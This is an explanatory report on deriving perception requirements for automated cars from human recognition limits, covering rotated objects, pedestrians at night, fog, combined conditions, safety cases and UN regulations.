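Caltech's labels are enough to separate many of these cases, because they include one box for the whole person and another for the visible part. If the visible box fills only the top of the larger one, the legs are hidden. An engineer can use the boxes to sort the test images by whether the person's lower part, upper part or one side is hidden, then set a limit for each group.

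### Unusual poses and viewing time

People recognise objects in unusual poses very well if they have time to look. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, 2024) made images of 51 kinds of object from 3D models, without backgrounds, in upright and rotated poses. Twenty-four people chose between two names for each object. Half saw each image for 40 ms and half for 150 ms, followed by a mask. All of them then saw the same images again with no time limit, and took about 2 seconds on average.

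| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Viewing time determines whether these poses count as tolerated. With no time limit, people did as well on rotated objects as on upright ones, so a requirement would have to include all the poses. At 150 ms, they were almost 10 points less accurate on rotated objects, so a requirement with a 2-point margin would exclude many of the poses. After correcting for guesses, people recognised about 98% of the rotated objects with no time limit, 77% at 150 ms and 40% at 40 ms.

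Time may not explain the whole difference, because in the untimed test people had already seen the images once and the two names were on the screen from the start. But accuracy on rotated objects also rose between 40 and 150 ms, where neither advantage applied.

An older finding suggests how the limit might depend on time. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites research from 1985 in which the time people needed to recognise everyday objects rose linearly with the angle from the upright pose. If recognition takes a fixed time a plus b for every degree, the largest angle that a person can handle in time T is

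θ = (T − a) / b.

For illustration, if a were 100 ms and b were 1 ms per degree, a person would tolerate a viewpoint change of 50° with 150 ms of viewing and 100° with 200 ms. A requirement for viewpoint should therefore always state the viewing time used to set its limit.

### How models cope with viewpoint

The image classifiers did much worse than people on rotated objects, but the choice of images exaggerates their weakness. Ollikka and colleagues used another network, EfficientNet, to find the poses, and it had misclassified 45 of the 96 rotated images. In earlier tests, EfficientNet misclassified only 14.5% of random poses. The five classifiers correctly classified 80.0% of the images EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% of those it had not. Weighting these results by the share of random poses that EfficientNet gets wrong raises the classifiers' average from 67% to about 76%, still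 far below people's 99%.

The artificial look of the images doesn't explain the errors either, because the classifiers scored between 91% and 100% when the objects had turned by only 10°. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, matched people on this test, although choosing between two names is easier than naming the object without help.

More training images would help only if they showed unusual poses, and such photographs are rare. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* notes that the best networks learned from hundreds of millions of images, and that collecting unusual poses on that scale is impractical. Developers can easily rotate a photograph within its own plane, but this doesn't show a new side of the object, such as the underside of a lorry. According to Ollikka and colleagues, networks trained on such rotated photographs still have trouble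 when the object itself turns to show a different side.

Recent vision-language models still have trouble with rotation in other tasks. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that nine open-source models were 84.2% accurate at telling whether an object had turned, but only 39.2% accurate at choosing roughly how far. People scored 88.9% on the second task, and guessing would give 33.3%. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), which tests whether models can recognize a scene from a new viewpoint, GPT-5.6 Luna answered every question correctly when the viewpoint stayed the same but only 31% when it changed. Guessing would give 25%. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports that many models can read the text in both an original image and a rotated version, but almost never predict from the original what the rotated version will say.

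These tests involve reasoning about a rotation, so they don't measure whether a model recognises an overturned lorry. They matter when the vehicle must also determine which way an object is facing. When a lorry turns, the label "lorry" should stay the same (be invariant), while the estimated heading should change with the lorry (be equivariant). An engineer has to test both, since a model can give the right label and the wrong heading.

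### Choosing the angles to test

Cars are familiar from behind, from the front and from the side, so an engineer should measure the angle from the nearest familiar view. The direction of the turn also matters, because a car that turns 90° on the road shows its side, while one that rolls 90° shows its roof or underside. Ollikka and colleagues noticed that people who had little time to look often failed when an object's long axis pointed towards them or when a characteristic part, such as a watch face, was out of sight. The same angle can therefore be easy for one object and hard for another. Some poses, such as a pedestrian crouching to tie a shoelace, are not rotations and need their own category.

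Accuracy also may not fall steadily as the angle increases. In *4MT-VLM*, the combined accuracy of 16 models was 15% at 135° and 23% at 180°. Networks in earlier object tests did worst at 90°. A component that passes at the largest angle may still fail at a smaller one, so the engineer has to test the angles in between.

As with frost, each participant can see only one version of each object. Testing ten viewing angles therefore requires either ten groups of people who see the same objects or many different objects of each kind.

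### How far away drivers recognise pedestrians

For darkness, researchers can measure how far away drivers recognise a pedestrian on a real road. In *Making night-time pedestrians safer using innovative clothing designs*, Black, Brough and colleagues (2023) asked 14 drivers aged 19 to 28, all with normal vision, to drive around a closed circuit without street lighting, using low-beam headlamps. Two experimenters walked in place at the roadside. The drivers tapped a pad as soon as they recognised a pedestrian, and a satellite positioning system recorded the car's position. These are the average recognition distances.

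| Clothing | Pedestrian facing the car | Pedestrian sideways to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective strips at the joints, 1.5 cm wide | 143 m | 149 m |
| Reflective strips at the joints, 0.75 cm wide | 134 m | 137 m |
| Sports clothing with some reflective material | 83 m | 66 m |
| Fluorescent yellow top, black trousers | 54 m | 54 m |
| Black top and trousers | 32 m | 36 m |

Fluorescent clothing needs ultraviolet light, which is missing at night, so the yellow top did much worse than the reflective strips. The position of the reflective material mattered as well as the amount. The narrow strips had 39 cm² of reflective material facing the car and the sports clothing had 45 cm², but drivers recognised a pedestrian wearing the strips from 50 metres further away. The strips were around the wrists, elbows, knees and ankles, so their movement showed that a person was walking. A single photograph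 can't show this movement, so an experiment with photographs would underestimate how well drivers recognise such a pedestrian.

The headlamp beam and glare also have large effects. In an earlier study on a closed road, researchers compared high and low beams with ten younger and ten older drivers. Without glare, the average recognition distance ranged from 0 metres for older drivers with low beams and a pedestrian in black to 220 metres for younger drivers with high beams and a pedestrian wearing reflective strips at the joints. With low beams and glare from other headlamps, drivers recognised only 5% of the pedestrians in black.

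Drivers' ability to recognise pedestrians at night varies with age and eyesight, even among people who may legally drive. Wood, Lacherez and Tyrrell, in *Seeing pedestrians at night*, found that older drivers recognised pedestrians from about half as far away as younger ones. Wood, Marszalek and colleagues (2012), in *Even moderate visual impairments degrade drivers' ability to see pedestrians at night*, gave 28 young adults blurred vision or simulated cataracts. Their average sharpness of vision stayed at 20/40 or better, which meets the usual standard for a driving licence in the United States, but they still became worse at recognising pedestrians. A standard eye test therefore can't identify the drivers whose night vision a requirement should represent.

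The closed-road distances are probably longer than those in ordinary driving, because the drivers were looking for pedestrians and there was no other traffic. Black and colleagues removed or moved a pedestrian on some laps to make the positions less predictable, but the drivers still knew that people were nearby.

Drivers at night also look for much longer than the 200 ms used in the photograph experiments. In *Night-time pedestrian conspicuity*, drivers looked at a pedestrian in a reflective vest for 6.1 seconds before responding, and for 3.4 seconds when the pedestrian also wore reflective markings at the joints.

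### From metres to seconds

A recognition distance is useful to an engineer because it shows whether a car could stop. The Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads* gives 45 metres for an average family car at 60 km/h on a dry road, of which the car covers 25 metres before the driver brakes. The Queensland Government's *Stopping distances* lists the assumptions, which are a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s². For speed v in metres per second and reaction time r, the stopping distance is

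s = r·v + v² / (2 × 7).

At 60 km/h, v is 16.7 m/s, and stopping takes 1.5 + 16.7/7, or about 3.9 seconds. A driver who recognises a pedestrian in black from 32.4 metres would reach that person in 1.9 seconds without braking. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, only 7.4 metres remain for braking, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 48 km/h. The real impact speed would be slightly lower, because the drivers in the experiment had already used part of their reaction time to tap the pad.

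The required distance depends on the whole vehicle as well as its perception component. An automated car travelling at 60 km/h would need about 28 metres to stop if it started to brake 0.5 seconds after the component first reported the pedestrian. If it waited for several matching frames before braking, the extra time would count as part of r.

The average distance also hides many late recognitions. For the pedestrian in black who faced the car, the average was 32 metres and the standard deviation was 23, so in some approaches the driver must have recognised the pedestrian only a few metres away. An engineer should therefore record the whole range of distances and calculate how often the driver could have stopped in time.

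### Why a darkened photograph is not a dark road

Darkening a daytime photograph by multiplying every pixel by the same number doesn't reproduce what happens to the eye at night. *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving* gives daylight as about 1,000 to 100,000 lux, a measure of the light falling on a surface, and night without artificial light as 0.0001 to 1 lux. In dim light, the eye relies more on its rods, which are very sensitive but do not distinguish colours. The centre of the retina, where vision is sharpest, has hardly any rods. Someone who looks at a dark photograph on a bright screen in a lit room is still using daytime vision.

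Headlamps also light the road very differently from the sun. The light that reaches a pedestrian from a headlamp falls roughly with the square of the distance, so at 60 metres it is a quarter of what it is at 30 metres. Darkening the whole photograph reduces near and far objects by the same proportion. It also leaves their contrast unchanged. Contrast can be written as

C = (L − B) / B,

where L is the luminance of the object, meaning how much light it sends towards the eye, and B is the luminance of its background. If software halves both, C stays the same. On a real road, a headlamp may light the pedestrian but not the trees behind, so the contrast changes. A daytime photograph also doesn't show how brightly reflective strips would shine in headlamps.

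Camera sensors also have a problem with low light, because light arrives at random moments as separate particles called photons. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the number varies by about √N from one exposure to the next.

| How the pixel became dark | Signal | Random variation | Variation as a share of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in daylight | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Software divides the original by 100 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
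| The scene has 1% of the light | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The darkened photograph therefore has much less noise than a real one taken with the same exposure. A longer exposure reduces the noise but blurs moving objects. Engineers can simulate some of these effects by adding the right noise to raw sensor data. Ordinary image files are less suitable because cameras have already adjusted their brightness and removed some of the noise.

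People can also perform differently on a photograph than in the scene it shows. Van der Burg and colleagues list resolution, brightness, colour and dynamic range (the span between the darkest and brightest parts) as possible causes, and note that their effects remain largely unexplored. A brightness limit from the 2022 experiment is therefore not evidence about night driving. An engineer should measure people's performance on a dark road, or at least on a calibrated screen in a dark room after their eyes have adapted, and test the component on night recordings from its own camera.

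### Visibility in fog

Visibility in metres describes the fog, but a driver can't recognise every object at that distance. By Koschmieder's law, the contrast of an object against a foggy background is

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−3d/V),

where C₀ is the contrast without fog, d is the distance and V is the visibility. A pedestrian in a grey coat might start with a contrast of 30%. With a visibility of 150 metres, this pedestrian's contrast falls to 5% at about 90 metres.

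People could recognise this pedestrian only within 20 metres if they needed a contrast of 20%, an invented figure. The fog experiment should therefore measure recognition distance at several known visibilities, with the method Black and colleagues used for darkness.

The daytime results don't apply at night, because the formula assumes even lighting. In daytime fog, the scattered light comes mainly from the sky. At night, much of it comes from the car's own headlamps and is strongest close to the car.

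### Several conditions at once

Separate limits for occlusion and darkness can't simply be combined into a joint limit. People who can recognise a half-hidden pedestrian by day and a fully visible one at dusk may still fail to recognise a half-hidden one at dusk.

This is true even if neither condition makes the other worse. Suppose people are right 95% of the time in good conditions and 93% of the time with either occlusion or darkness at its limit. In log-odds, each condition lowers performance from 2.94 to 2.59, a loss of 0.36. If the losses add, performance under both conditions is 2.23, or 90.3%. Accuracy stays within a 2-point margin under either condition alone but falls by 4.7 points under both.

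Conditions can also interact. In the experiment by Black and colleagues, the direction the pedestrian faced had no significant effect on recognition distance when averaged over all clothing. But drivers recognised the sports clothing from 18 metres further away when the pedestrian faced the car, probably because more of its reflective material was then visible. Direction made no significant difference for the strips at the joints. An engineer who tested direction with only one kind of clothing could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

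Testing every combination takes far too many answers. With five levels each of hidden share, angle, light and visibility, and three choices for the part that is hidden, there are

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 1,875 combinations.

At 500 answers for each cell of the grid, the experiment needs 937,500 answers. With photographs at 2 seconds per answer, that is about 520 hours of answering time, which could be feasible in a large online experiment. It is not feasible on a real road. Black and colleagues collected 336 recognition distances for their analysis, and the full grid would take about 2,800 experiments of that size.

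Most of these answers would also be wasted on combinations that nearly everybody or nearly nobody can recognise. The engineer needs the boundary between the combinations that people tolerate and those that they don't. Adaptive sampling looks for this boundary by using earlier answers to choose the next combination. For the hidden share h and the darkness k, it could work as follows:

1. Collect a few answers at widely spaced combinations, including good conditions.
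2. Fit a surface that predicts accuracy, such as m(h, k) = g + (a − g) / (1 + e^(b₀ + b₁h + b₂k + b₃hk)). Here g is the accuracy from guessing, a is the highest accuracy that people reach, and b₃ measures the interaction.
3. Find the combinations where the surface is close to the lowest acceptable accuracy and the prediction is still uncertain.
4. Test new photographs at those combinations, then fit the surface again.
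5. Stop when the position of the boundary is certain enough.
6. Check the result with new participants, both near the boundary and at some randomly chosen combinations.

Two conditions with ten levels each give 100 combinations. If recognition never improves as either condition gets worse, the boundary passes through at most 19 of them. Collecting 500 answers for each of these takes at most 9,500 answers, plus those needed to find the boundary, instead of 50,000 for the whole grid. The saving grows with the number of conditions.

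The random checks in step 6 are necessary because the fitted surface may have the wrong shape. In the viewpoint results, models did worse at 135° than at 180°. If people's accuracy also dipped at an intermediate angle, a method that assumed a steady decline could miss the dip.

### A requirement in physical units

The closed-road data support a requirement for one combination, a pedestrian in a yellow top and black trousers on an unlit road. The human reference is the drivers' average recognition distance of 54 metres. The stopping distance of 45 metres at 60 km/h sets a separate condition, because a good average could still include many late detections. The requirement excludes hidden pedestrians and fog because the experiment included neither.

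This requirement is only an illustration and assumes a straight, level, dry, unlit road with at most 1 lux of natural light, visibility of at least 10 km and no oncoming headlamps. The vehicle approaches at 60 km/h on low beam. An adult in a fluorescent yellow top and black trousers walks in place at the roadside, facing the vehicle or sideways to it, with no part of the body hidden. The component must first report a pedestrian at an average distance of at least 54 metres, and at 45 metres or more in at least 95% of approaches. The test must show both with 95% confidence.

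## Deciding whether human tolerance is the right bar

If a perception component recognised a pedestrian in black on an unlit road no earlier than drivers do, the car would often be unable to stop in time. Human performance can therefore be a sensible minimum for the component and still be too low to make the vehicle safe.

### Reasons to measure against people

A driver's eyesight is an obvious reference for a component that takes over the driver's task. Hu and colleagues say that such a component should, at a minimum, tolerate whatever visual conditions people tolerate, so they don't claim that this is enough.

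A measured limit is also easier to defend than a number somebody picked. If a supplier wants to test frost up to a Δv of 0.5 and a car maker wants 0.9, neither has a reason the other must accept. An experiment with people provides one, and either side can repeat it. The margin, the viewing time and the choice of participants still affect the result, but both sides can see and dispute those choices.

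Berry argues more generally in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* that engineers have to compare a program with people who do the same task, because nobody can fully specify a task such as finding stop signs in images. Experts label a set of images, and the engineer calculates their average recall and precision. In a life-critical task, the program should at least match both averages, because otherwise it would be better to leave the task to people.

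The specification must also include how the program's output will be used. In Berry's example, a program searches 1,000 images, 200 of which contain stop signs, to collect training data. It returns 400 images, of which 190 contain a sign, so its recall is 95% and its precision is 47.5%. The low precision is acceptable because people can check the results, and they have only 400 images to look through instead of 1,000. In a moving car, nobody has time to check. The same precision would make the car brake for signs that don't exist, and the driver behind might run into it.

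A car that matched people's recall and precision could still have more accidents than a human driver, although Berry claims it would not. Both could miss 1% of signs, but the person may miss faded signs far away while the car's program misses clear signs at the point where the car has to brake. Berry's human figures of about 99% are also a guess, as the paper acknowledges.

Another problem with using experts' labels as the correct answers is that if all the experts miss a sign, a program's correct detection of it is counted as a false alarm. The frost experiments avoid this because they take the correct answer from the clear photograph.

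### Conditions in which people fail

A requirement that ends at the human limit doesn't cover the fog or darkness in which drivers see too badly to avoid a crash. A component could meet the requirement and still fail in the conditions where a better one would save lives.

The best reply is that the limit only marks where one test ends. Beyond it, the vehicle must still avoid pedestrians, whether by using another sensor, driving more slowly or not driving at all. This reply works only if that requirement is written down too, so every limit for frost or fog should come with a statement of what the vehicle must do in worse conditions.

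### What a camera and an eye can each detect

Low sun can turn part of a camera image pure white. A driver, whose eyes can handle a wider range of brightness, might still make out a pedestrian beside the glare. No software could find a pedestrian whom the camera didn't record, but the pedestrian is in just as much danger whether the camera or the software fails. The developer has to change the camera, add a sensor or keep the vehicle off the road in low sun.

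Experiments with photographs can hide this weakness. Participants look at the camera's image, so if glare has erased the pedestrian, they miss the pedestrian too, and the measured limit goes down. A worse camera would then lead to an easier requirement. An engineer who wants to include the camera in the comparison has to measure what people see from the driver's seat, as the night-driving studies did.

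The human bar can be too low when a vehicle has sensors that detect what people can't see. An infrared camera may detect a warm pedestrian whom a driver can't see, and radar doesn't depend on visible light. The engineer can apply the human limit to the sensors' combined output and let one sensor make up for another.

Berry mentions a start-up with a similar plan for medical decisions. None of its programs finds more than half of the correct answers, but they find mostly different ones, so the company could run them all and combine the results. The benefit depends on how much the failures overlap. If two sensors each miss 10% of pedestrians, both will miss the same pedestrian only 1% of the time if their misses are independent, but up to 10% of the time if heavy rain causes all the misses.

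### Motion, context and caution

Drivers expect people near a bus stop and slow down when they can't see well. A tolerance limit measured by briefly showing people a single photograph doesn't account for this, or for the benefits of motion and a longer look. Testing people with video or on a closed road solves much of the problem.

Caution is harder to include because it changes how well a driver needs to see. A driver might notice a vague shape at 60 metres, lift off the accelerator, and be travelling more slowly by the time they recognise a pedestrian at 30 metres. In a forced-choice task, the driver's response at 60 metres would count as a wrong answer or a lucky guess.

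Requirements for the vehicle's behaviour can cover caution if the perception component supplies the necessary information. That component should report objects it has detected but can't yet classify, and estimate how far it can currently see. A requirement that only compares labels covers neither output.

### Unfamiliar objects and dangerous errors

A component can meet the frost requirement for cars and still fail to recognise a horse-drawn carriage on a clear day, because Hu and colleagues' requirement covers only changes to images of objects that the component is supposed to know. An engineer needs separate requirements for which objects the component must recognise and for how it reports an obstacle that fits none of its labels.

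The tolerated range also treats all mistakes alike. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe how the risk from a technical fault depends on how often it occurs, how long the vehicle spends in situations where the fault could hurt somebody, whether anyone can still control the outcome, and how severe the harm would be.

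Suppose two detectors each miss 2 of 100 pedestrians when tested on single images. One misses them at 80 metres but detects them by 60 metres. The other misses them at 25 metres, when a car at 60 km/h can no longer stop. Their recall is the same, but only the second detector's misses lead to collisions. An engineer can account for this by scoring both people and components on the objects the vehicle would have to react to.

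### A safety argument for a pedestrian in fog

A safety argument, or safety case, is a set of claims, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. In this example, an automated car is driving along a country road in daytime fog with a visibility of 150 metres, and a pedestrian in a grey coat is standing in its lane. The figures for eyesight, braking and traffic are invented.

1. **Hazard.** The car may fail to stop for the pedestrian.
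2. **Detection distance.** The car starts to brake 0.5 seconds after the component reports the pedestrian, slows at 5 m/s² on the damp road, and has to stop 5 metres short. At a speed of v metres per second, it needs d = 0.5v + v²/10 + 5. At 60 km/h, this is 41 metres.
3. **Human limit.** People who need a contrast of 20% can recognise this pedestrian from about 20 metres.
4. **Component requirement.** To drive at 60 km/h, the car needs a component that detects the pedestrian from twice as far as people do. If the component only matches people, the car must be able to stop within 20 metres, which limits it to 36 km/h.
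5. **Test evidence.** The developer chooses 36 km/h and has to show that the component reports the pedestrian from at least 20.3 metres in 99% of approaches. If 299 independent approaches contain no late report, the developer can claim this with 95% confidence, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. With one late report, the test needs 473 approaches.
6. **Response outside the range.** If visibility drops below 150 metres, the car slows down further or stops.

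With the same brakes and the same 5-metre gap, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would have to slow to about 25 km/h. The automated car reacts sooner, so it can drive faster than this without seeing any further.

The distance at which people recognise the pedestrian is proportional to the visibility, so each visibility has its own maximum speed.

| Visibility | Distance at which people recognise the pedestrian | Maximum speed for a component that matches them |
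|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 41 m | 59 km/h |
| 200 m | 27 m | 45 km/h |
| 150 m | 20 m | 36 km/h |
| 100 m | 14 m | 25 km/h |
| 50 m | 7 m | 9 km/h |

These speeds depend on the car's measurement of visibility. If the car measures 150 metres when visibility is actually 100 metres, it drives at 36 km/h but detects the pedestrian from only 13.5 metres, and hits them at about 15 km/h. The argument therefore needs evidence that the car rarely overestimates visibility, and the speed limit should allow for any remaining error.

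Handing control to a person is a poor first response to thick fog. In this example, the person can't recognise the pedestrian until 20 metres away either, and takes longer to react than the car does. The car should slow down before it hands over. At a visibility of 50 metres, it would make more sense to stop, preferably off the road, because a car stopped in its lane in fog is a hazard to the traffic behind.

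### What the rules ask for in late 2026

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h. According to the United Nations treaty record, it has been in force since January 2021. It includes responses like those in the fog example. The system sets its maximum speed by what its sensors can do in the current conditions, and bad weather can trigger a request for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system manoeuvres to minimise the risk. But the regulation applies only to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited, so a manufacturer couldn't use it to get the car in the example approved.

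Under this regulation, the system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that a simulated skilled and attentive driver determines which collisions count as preventable in three types of traffic scenario. The simulation represents how a driver reacts to an emergency, not how much fog or frost the driver can see through.

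Regulation No. 157, however, requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. Nolte and colleagues also point out that, under the regulation, automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that a competent driver could not.

A newer pair of UN rules covers automated driving more broadly, including vehicles that never need a driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, while the global technical regulation is a template each country can choose to adopt. Both require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

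The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules in June 2026. The binding one, draft Regulation No. 185, can't enter into force before the end of January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. That is later than UN News (2026) expected, which was about a month after adoption.

Neither Regulation No. 157 nor the new rules require manufacturers to measure the limits of human vision. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft technical regulation requires manufacturers to describe the weather and lighting in which a vehicle will operate, but sets no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers must instead make a safety case and support it with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.

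Manufacturers also have some freedom in how they define the competent and careful driver. A proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls this driver a "technology-neutral comparator" and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea, without presuming that any one approach is better than the others. Under this text, a manufacturer could offer measured human limits as part of its evidence but would not have to. The UN forum could adopt the final guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

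The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, told the American road safety regulator that the comparison with a competent and careful driver "lacks objective measurement criteria". The Alliance supports the technical regulation overall but would prefer measurable criteria for specific scenarios. The industry has an interest in rules that are easy to certify against, but the complaint is accurate, since the requirement doesn't define how well such a driver performs.

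A measured recognition distance in fog would supply part of the missing definition. The existing data are not enough, because they come from online participants looking at photographs, while the rules refer to a competent and careful driver. An engineer would need to measure licensed drivers, choose a percentile, and account for how much careful drivers slow down.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. Nolte and colleagues describe the standard as separating gaps in the specification from a lack of technical capability within the operational design domain. A missing requirement for fog is a gap in the specification, while a component that can't detect pedestrians from as far away as the requirement demands lacks capability. Measuring human limits can help to write the missing requirement, but it doesn't improve the component.

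### Other ways to set the bar

For the pedestrian in fog, the alternatives give very different distances. The sensor's range here is another invented figure.

| Basis for the bar | Required detection distance at 60 km/h |
|---|---|
| What people recognise | 20 m |
| What the car needs in order to stop | 41 m |
| The best available sensor, if it detects the pedestrian from 70 m | 70 m |
| Crash statistics | No distance |

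Crash statistics measure the outcome that matters most, and they reflect caution, reaction time and everything else that affects safety. But serious crashes are rare. If careful drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, an automated fleet would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A thousand cars each driving 60,000 kilometres a year would take five years, and the developer would probably have retrained the perception component many times by then.

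Automated cars can also have a lower overall crash rate than human drivers and still be more dangerous in some conditions. Suppose that, per billion kilometres driven, careful drivers have 90 serious crashes in clear weather and 10 in fog, while automated cars have 45 and 30. The automated cars have a quarter fewer crashes in total but three times as many in fog. Nolte and colleagues report that Regulation No. 157 and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles both define unreasonable risk by the overall level of risk. A separate limit for each condition, based on human driving, would reveal the problem in fog.

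An engineer can also derive the bar from the hazard alone, working backwards from an acceptable number of collisions. Suppose the target is at most one collision per 100 million kilometres with a pedestrian in the car's lane in fog, the car meets such a pedestrian once every 100,000 kilometres, and half of all late reports end in a collision. The car then has 1,000 such encounters in 100 million kilometres, so at most two reports can be late. The component must report on time in 99.8% of encounters, and the developer needs 1,497 approaches without a late report to show this with 95% confidence.

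This method depends on traffic estimates that may be badly wrong, and it can produce a requirement that no component can meet at a useful speed. Nolte and colleagues note that an overly cautious vehicle provides less of the mobility people want, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

At low speed, a bar based only on stopping distance can be weaker than the human one. At 20 km/h, the car in the example needs to detect the pedestrian from 11 metres, but people can do so from 20. If the larger of the two distances is required, a developer can't use a low speed to justify a component that sees worse than a driver, or use the human limit to justify a car that can't stop in time.

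A bar based on the best available sensor would address collisions that people can't avoid but machines can. However, it would rise whenever a better sensor came out, and it could make vehicles too expensive even if they were already much safer than human drivers. Sidley reports that the draft technical regulation doesn't require any particular technology. A regulator that wanted such a bar could set a detection distance that several sensors on the market already achieve, and revise it every few years.
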